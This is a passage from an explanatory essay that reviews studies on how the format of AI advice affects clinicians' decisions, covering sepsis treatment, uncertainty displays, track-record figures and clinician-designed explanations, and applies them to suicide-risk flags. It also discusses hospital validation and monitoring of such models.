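AI advice can also leave more of the decision to the clinician. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this in their sepsis experiment, which gave critical care physicians advice that was often poor. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw options to avoid. Most physicians also decided one case without the AI.

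| Advice | Physicians chose the best treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types was clearly better than having no AI. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did best, and clearly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the more open formats were meant to protect physicians from bad advice.

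Physicians often adjusted a poor recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. They chose a slightly different dose of fluid or vasopressor, and treatments close to the recommended one were much more likely to be the best choice than more distant ones. But they also chose the AI's exact recommendation 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without the AI, and this increase was not measurably smaller when the recommendation was poor. A clinician could similarly adjust advice about suicide risk, for example by offering a safety plan and an early appointment when the software recommends admission.

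The wording of an AI's output may matter more when the choice is between two very different actions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues had participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and choose whether to send medical help or call the police. Jackson and colleagues report that participants agreed with the AI more when it told them what to do than when it gave neutral information. If a model may be biased, a hospital might therefore prefer a flag that states the estimated risk over one that recommends admission.

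### Showing how uncertain the model is

Clinicians could rely on a model more selectively if they knew when it was likely to be wrong. Diagnostic software can show the probability that each diagnosis is right. This helps only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

A suicide model outputs a probability, and that estimate is itself uncertain. To measure the uncertainty, a developer might train 100 versions of the model on slightly different samples of patients. If their estimates for one patient range from 4% to 6%, the data support an estimate of 5% fairly well. A range of 1% to 20% means the data provide little basis for an estimate, perhaps because they include few similar patients. Even a narrow range doesn't show whether the patient will attempt suicide, but a clinician could easily mistake a precise estimate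 for a confident prediction of an attempt.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed clinicians the AI's certainty. One was Prinster's X-ray experiment, in which the effect of the explanations depended on both the AI's displayed confidence and the doctors' expertise. In the other, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the displayed certainty was high, perhaps because they stopped checking the AI's answers. A certainty display takes up little screen space, but it can do harm if the model is often wrong when its displayed certainty is high.

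### Showing how it did on similar patients

A hospital could also show clinicians the model's track record. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which sharing an AI's performance figures increased clinicians' trust. But an overall figure could increase their trust even in cases where the model performs badly.

Sivaraman and colleagues' model shows how this could happen. Before their experiment, they tested it on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. They estimated a score for the AI's treatments and for those the original clinicians chose, based on how patients fared by discharge and changes in how ill they were. Overall, the AI's treatments scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians'. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower. This lower score could be due to chance, but the AI clearly compared less well with the clinicians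 for these patients than for the rest. The overall figure would mislead a doctor treating one of them.

Figures for similar patients are more relevant but less precise. Suppose a suicide model has flagged 100 earlier patients who resemble the current patient, and five of them attempted suicide. The model's positive predictive value for this group is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If the hospital defines "similar" more strictly, the group shrinks and the interval widens.

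This kind of information may still be more useful than an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites experiments in which people became better at telling good advice from bad when they learned how likely the advice was to be correct, or where the AI tended to be accurate. The finding about clinicians concerns only their trust, so it doesn't show that they would also become better at judging advice.

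### Training with feedback on errors

Clinicians could learn a model's weaknesses by practising on old cases. They would make a decision, see the model's advice, decide again and then find out what happened to the patient. However, none of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed their use of AI over time.

General teaching about AI is not a good substitute. Jackson and colleagues report that an educational intervention didn't change clinicians' trust, and that greater knowledge of AI either made no difference to their decisions or was associated with worse ones.

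Clinicians get poor feedback on suicide risk flags in everyday work. If 5% of flagged patients make an attempt within a year, a clinician who sees 20 of them has a 36% chance that none will. She might then decide that the flags are useless, while a colleague who has two patients make an attempt might decide that they are very accurate. Neither can tell whether a patient who did well was never in danger or was helped by a safety plan. Practice on past records would let clinicians see far more outcomes in an afternoon, but it would take time away from patients, and the records would leave out much of what a clinician learns by talking to someone.

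### Breaking advice into parts

A model that combines several kinds of information could also show a separate prediction from each. A clinician might then notice a conflict that the combined score hides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea on 240 laypeople with some experience of buying used cars. They judged whether a car's price was reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI used photographs and technical details. Half of the participants saw only its combined verdict, while the others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details.

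| | Only the combined verdict | Separate verdicts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice when the parts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice when the parts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed right advice when the parts disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice when the parts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People were more likely to follow the advice when they saw that the parts agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. Agreement was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed. The separate verdicts also came from the same language model, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it might have seemed.

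A suicide model that scored the coded record and the clinical notes separately could mislead clinicians in the same way. Both scores might be high because both sources mention the same previous attempt. The researchers suggest showing the parts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the AI's reliability, but they haven't tested this.

Explanations might be more useful if people could check them against facts. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 laypeople an AI's verdicts, some of them wrong, on factual claims and let them open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, even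 when they had a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the documents. The preference is sensible because a document can show that a verdict is wrong, although what people find useful doesn't always improve their decisions. A suicide risk flag could similarly link each listed factor to its dated entry in the patient's record.

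### Explanations designed with clinicians

Clinicians might also make better use of explanations if they helped to design them. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to design explanations for a tool that reads interview transcripts and identifies people at high risk of psychosis. The software divides each interview into 15 symptom areas, such as ideas of guilt. One language model summarises what the person said about each area, and another classifies the summaries. SHAP then calculates how much each word contributed to the classification.

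A standard SHAP chart lists single words, which give little information about a patient out of context. In consultation with clinicians, the team developed alternatives, including a bar chart of symptom areas, the sentence that contributed most, and a short narrative with a quotation from the interview. Twenty-eight clinical experts rated the interpretability of each format on a five-point scale. The standard SHAP chart averaged 2.18 and a word-by-word heatmap 2.50. The symptom chart averaged 3.71, and a symptom chart combined with a narrative scored highest, at 4.32.

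These are only preferences. The experts made no decisions about patients with the tool, and nobody tested whether the new formats helped them notice a wrong classification. In the study of blood products before operations, adding a clinical interpretation made doctors follow the advice more, without any check that the advice was right. An explanation that fits the way clinicians think could therefore make wrong classifications more convincing as well as right ones.

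The new formats may also be less faithful than the charts they replace. A third language model writes the narrative from the text around the sentence that SHAP picked out, and it could add or soften something. The quotation is the safest part because a clinician can look for it in the transcript. Fong and colleagues plan to pilot the tool at 24 sites. They could include some wrong classifications in the pilot and compare the decisions clinicians make using the old and new formats.

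### Can validation replace explanations?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rather rely on rigorous testing than on explanations. That means external validation before a hospital installs a model and monitoring afterwards. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 5%, but only 20 attempt suicide instead of the expected 50. The hospital should find out why, and may need to rescale the scores. A clinician could not discover the overestimate from an explanation of one patient's score. Monitoring should also catch discrepancies like the one at Vanderbilt, where the hospital recorded no attempts.

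Monitoring can mislead a hospital when clinicians respond well to flags, because the attempts they prevent make the model seem to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital then lowered the scores, it could stop flagging the patients it had been helping. It could avoid this by randomly withholding some flags and comparing the results, but many hospitals would understandably refuse to withhold a warning about suicide.

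Tests of the model alone can also miss what happens when clinicians use it. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who saw the model's often poor recommendations made much better choices than the model would have. Nobody could have predicted this from the model's average performance on old records. Hospitals therefore need to test clinicians and the model together, including on cases where the model is wrong.

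Even then, validation measures a model's average performance, so a clinician can't use it to tell whether one patient's flag depends on a mistake in the record. If one flag in 50 came from such a mistake, the model's overall predictive value would hardly change, but those patients' flags would be baseless. A list of the entries behind the score, with dates and links to the record, would let her find the mistake quickly, though she would still have to ask the patient how he is.
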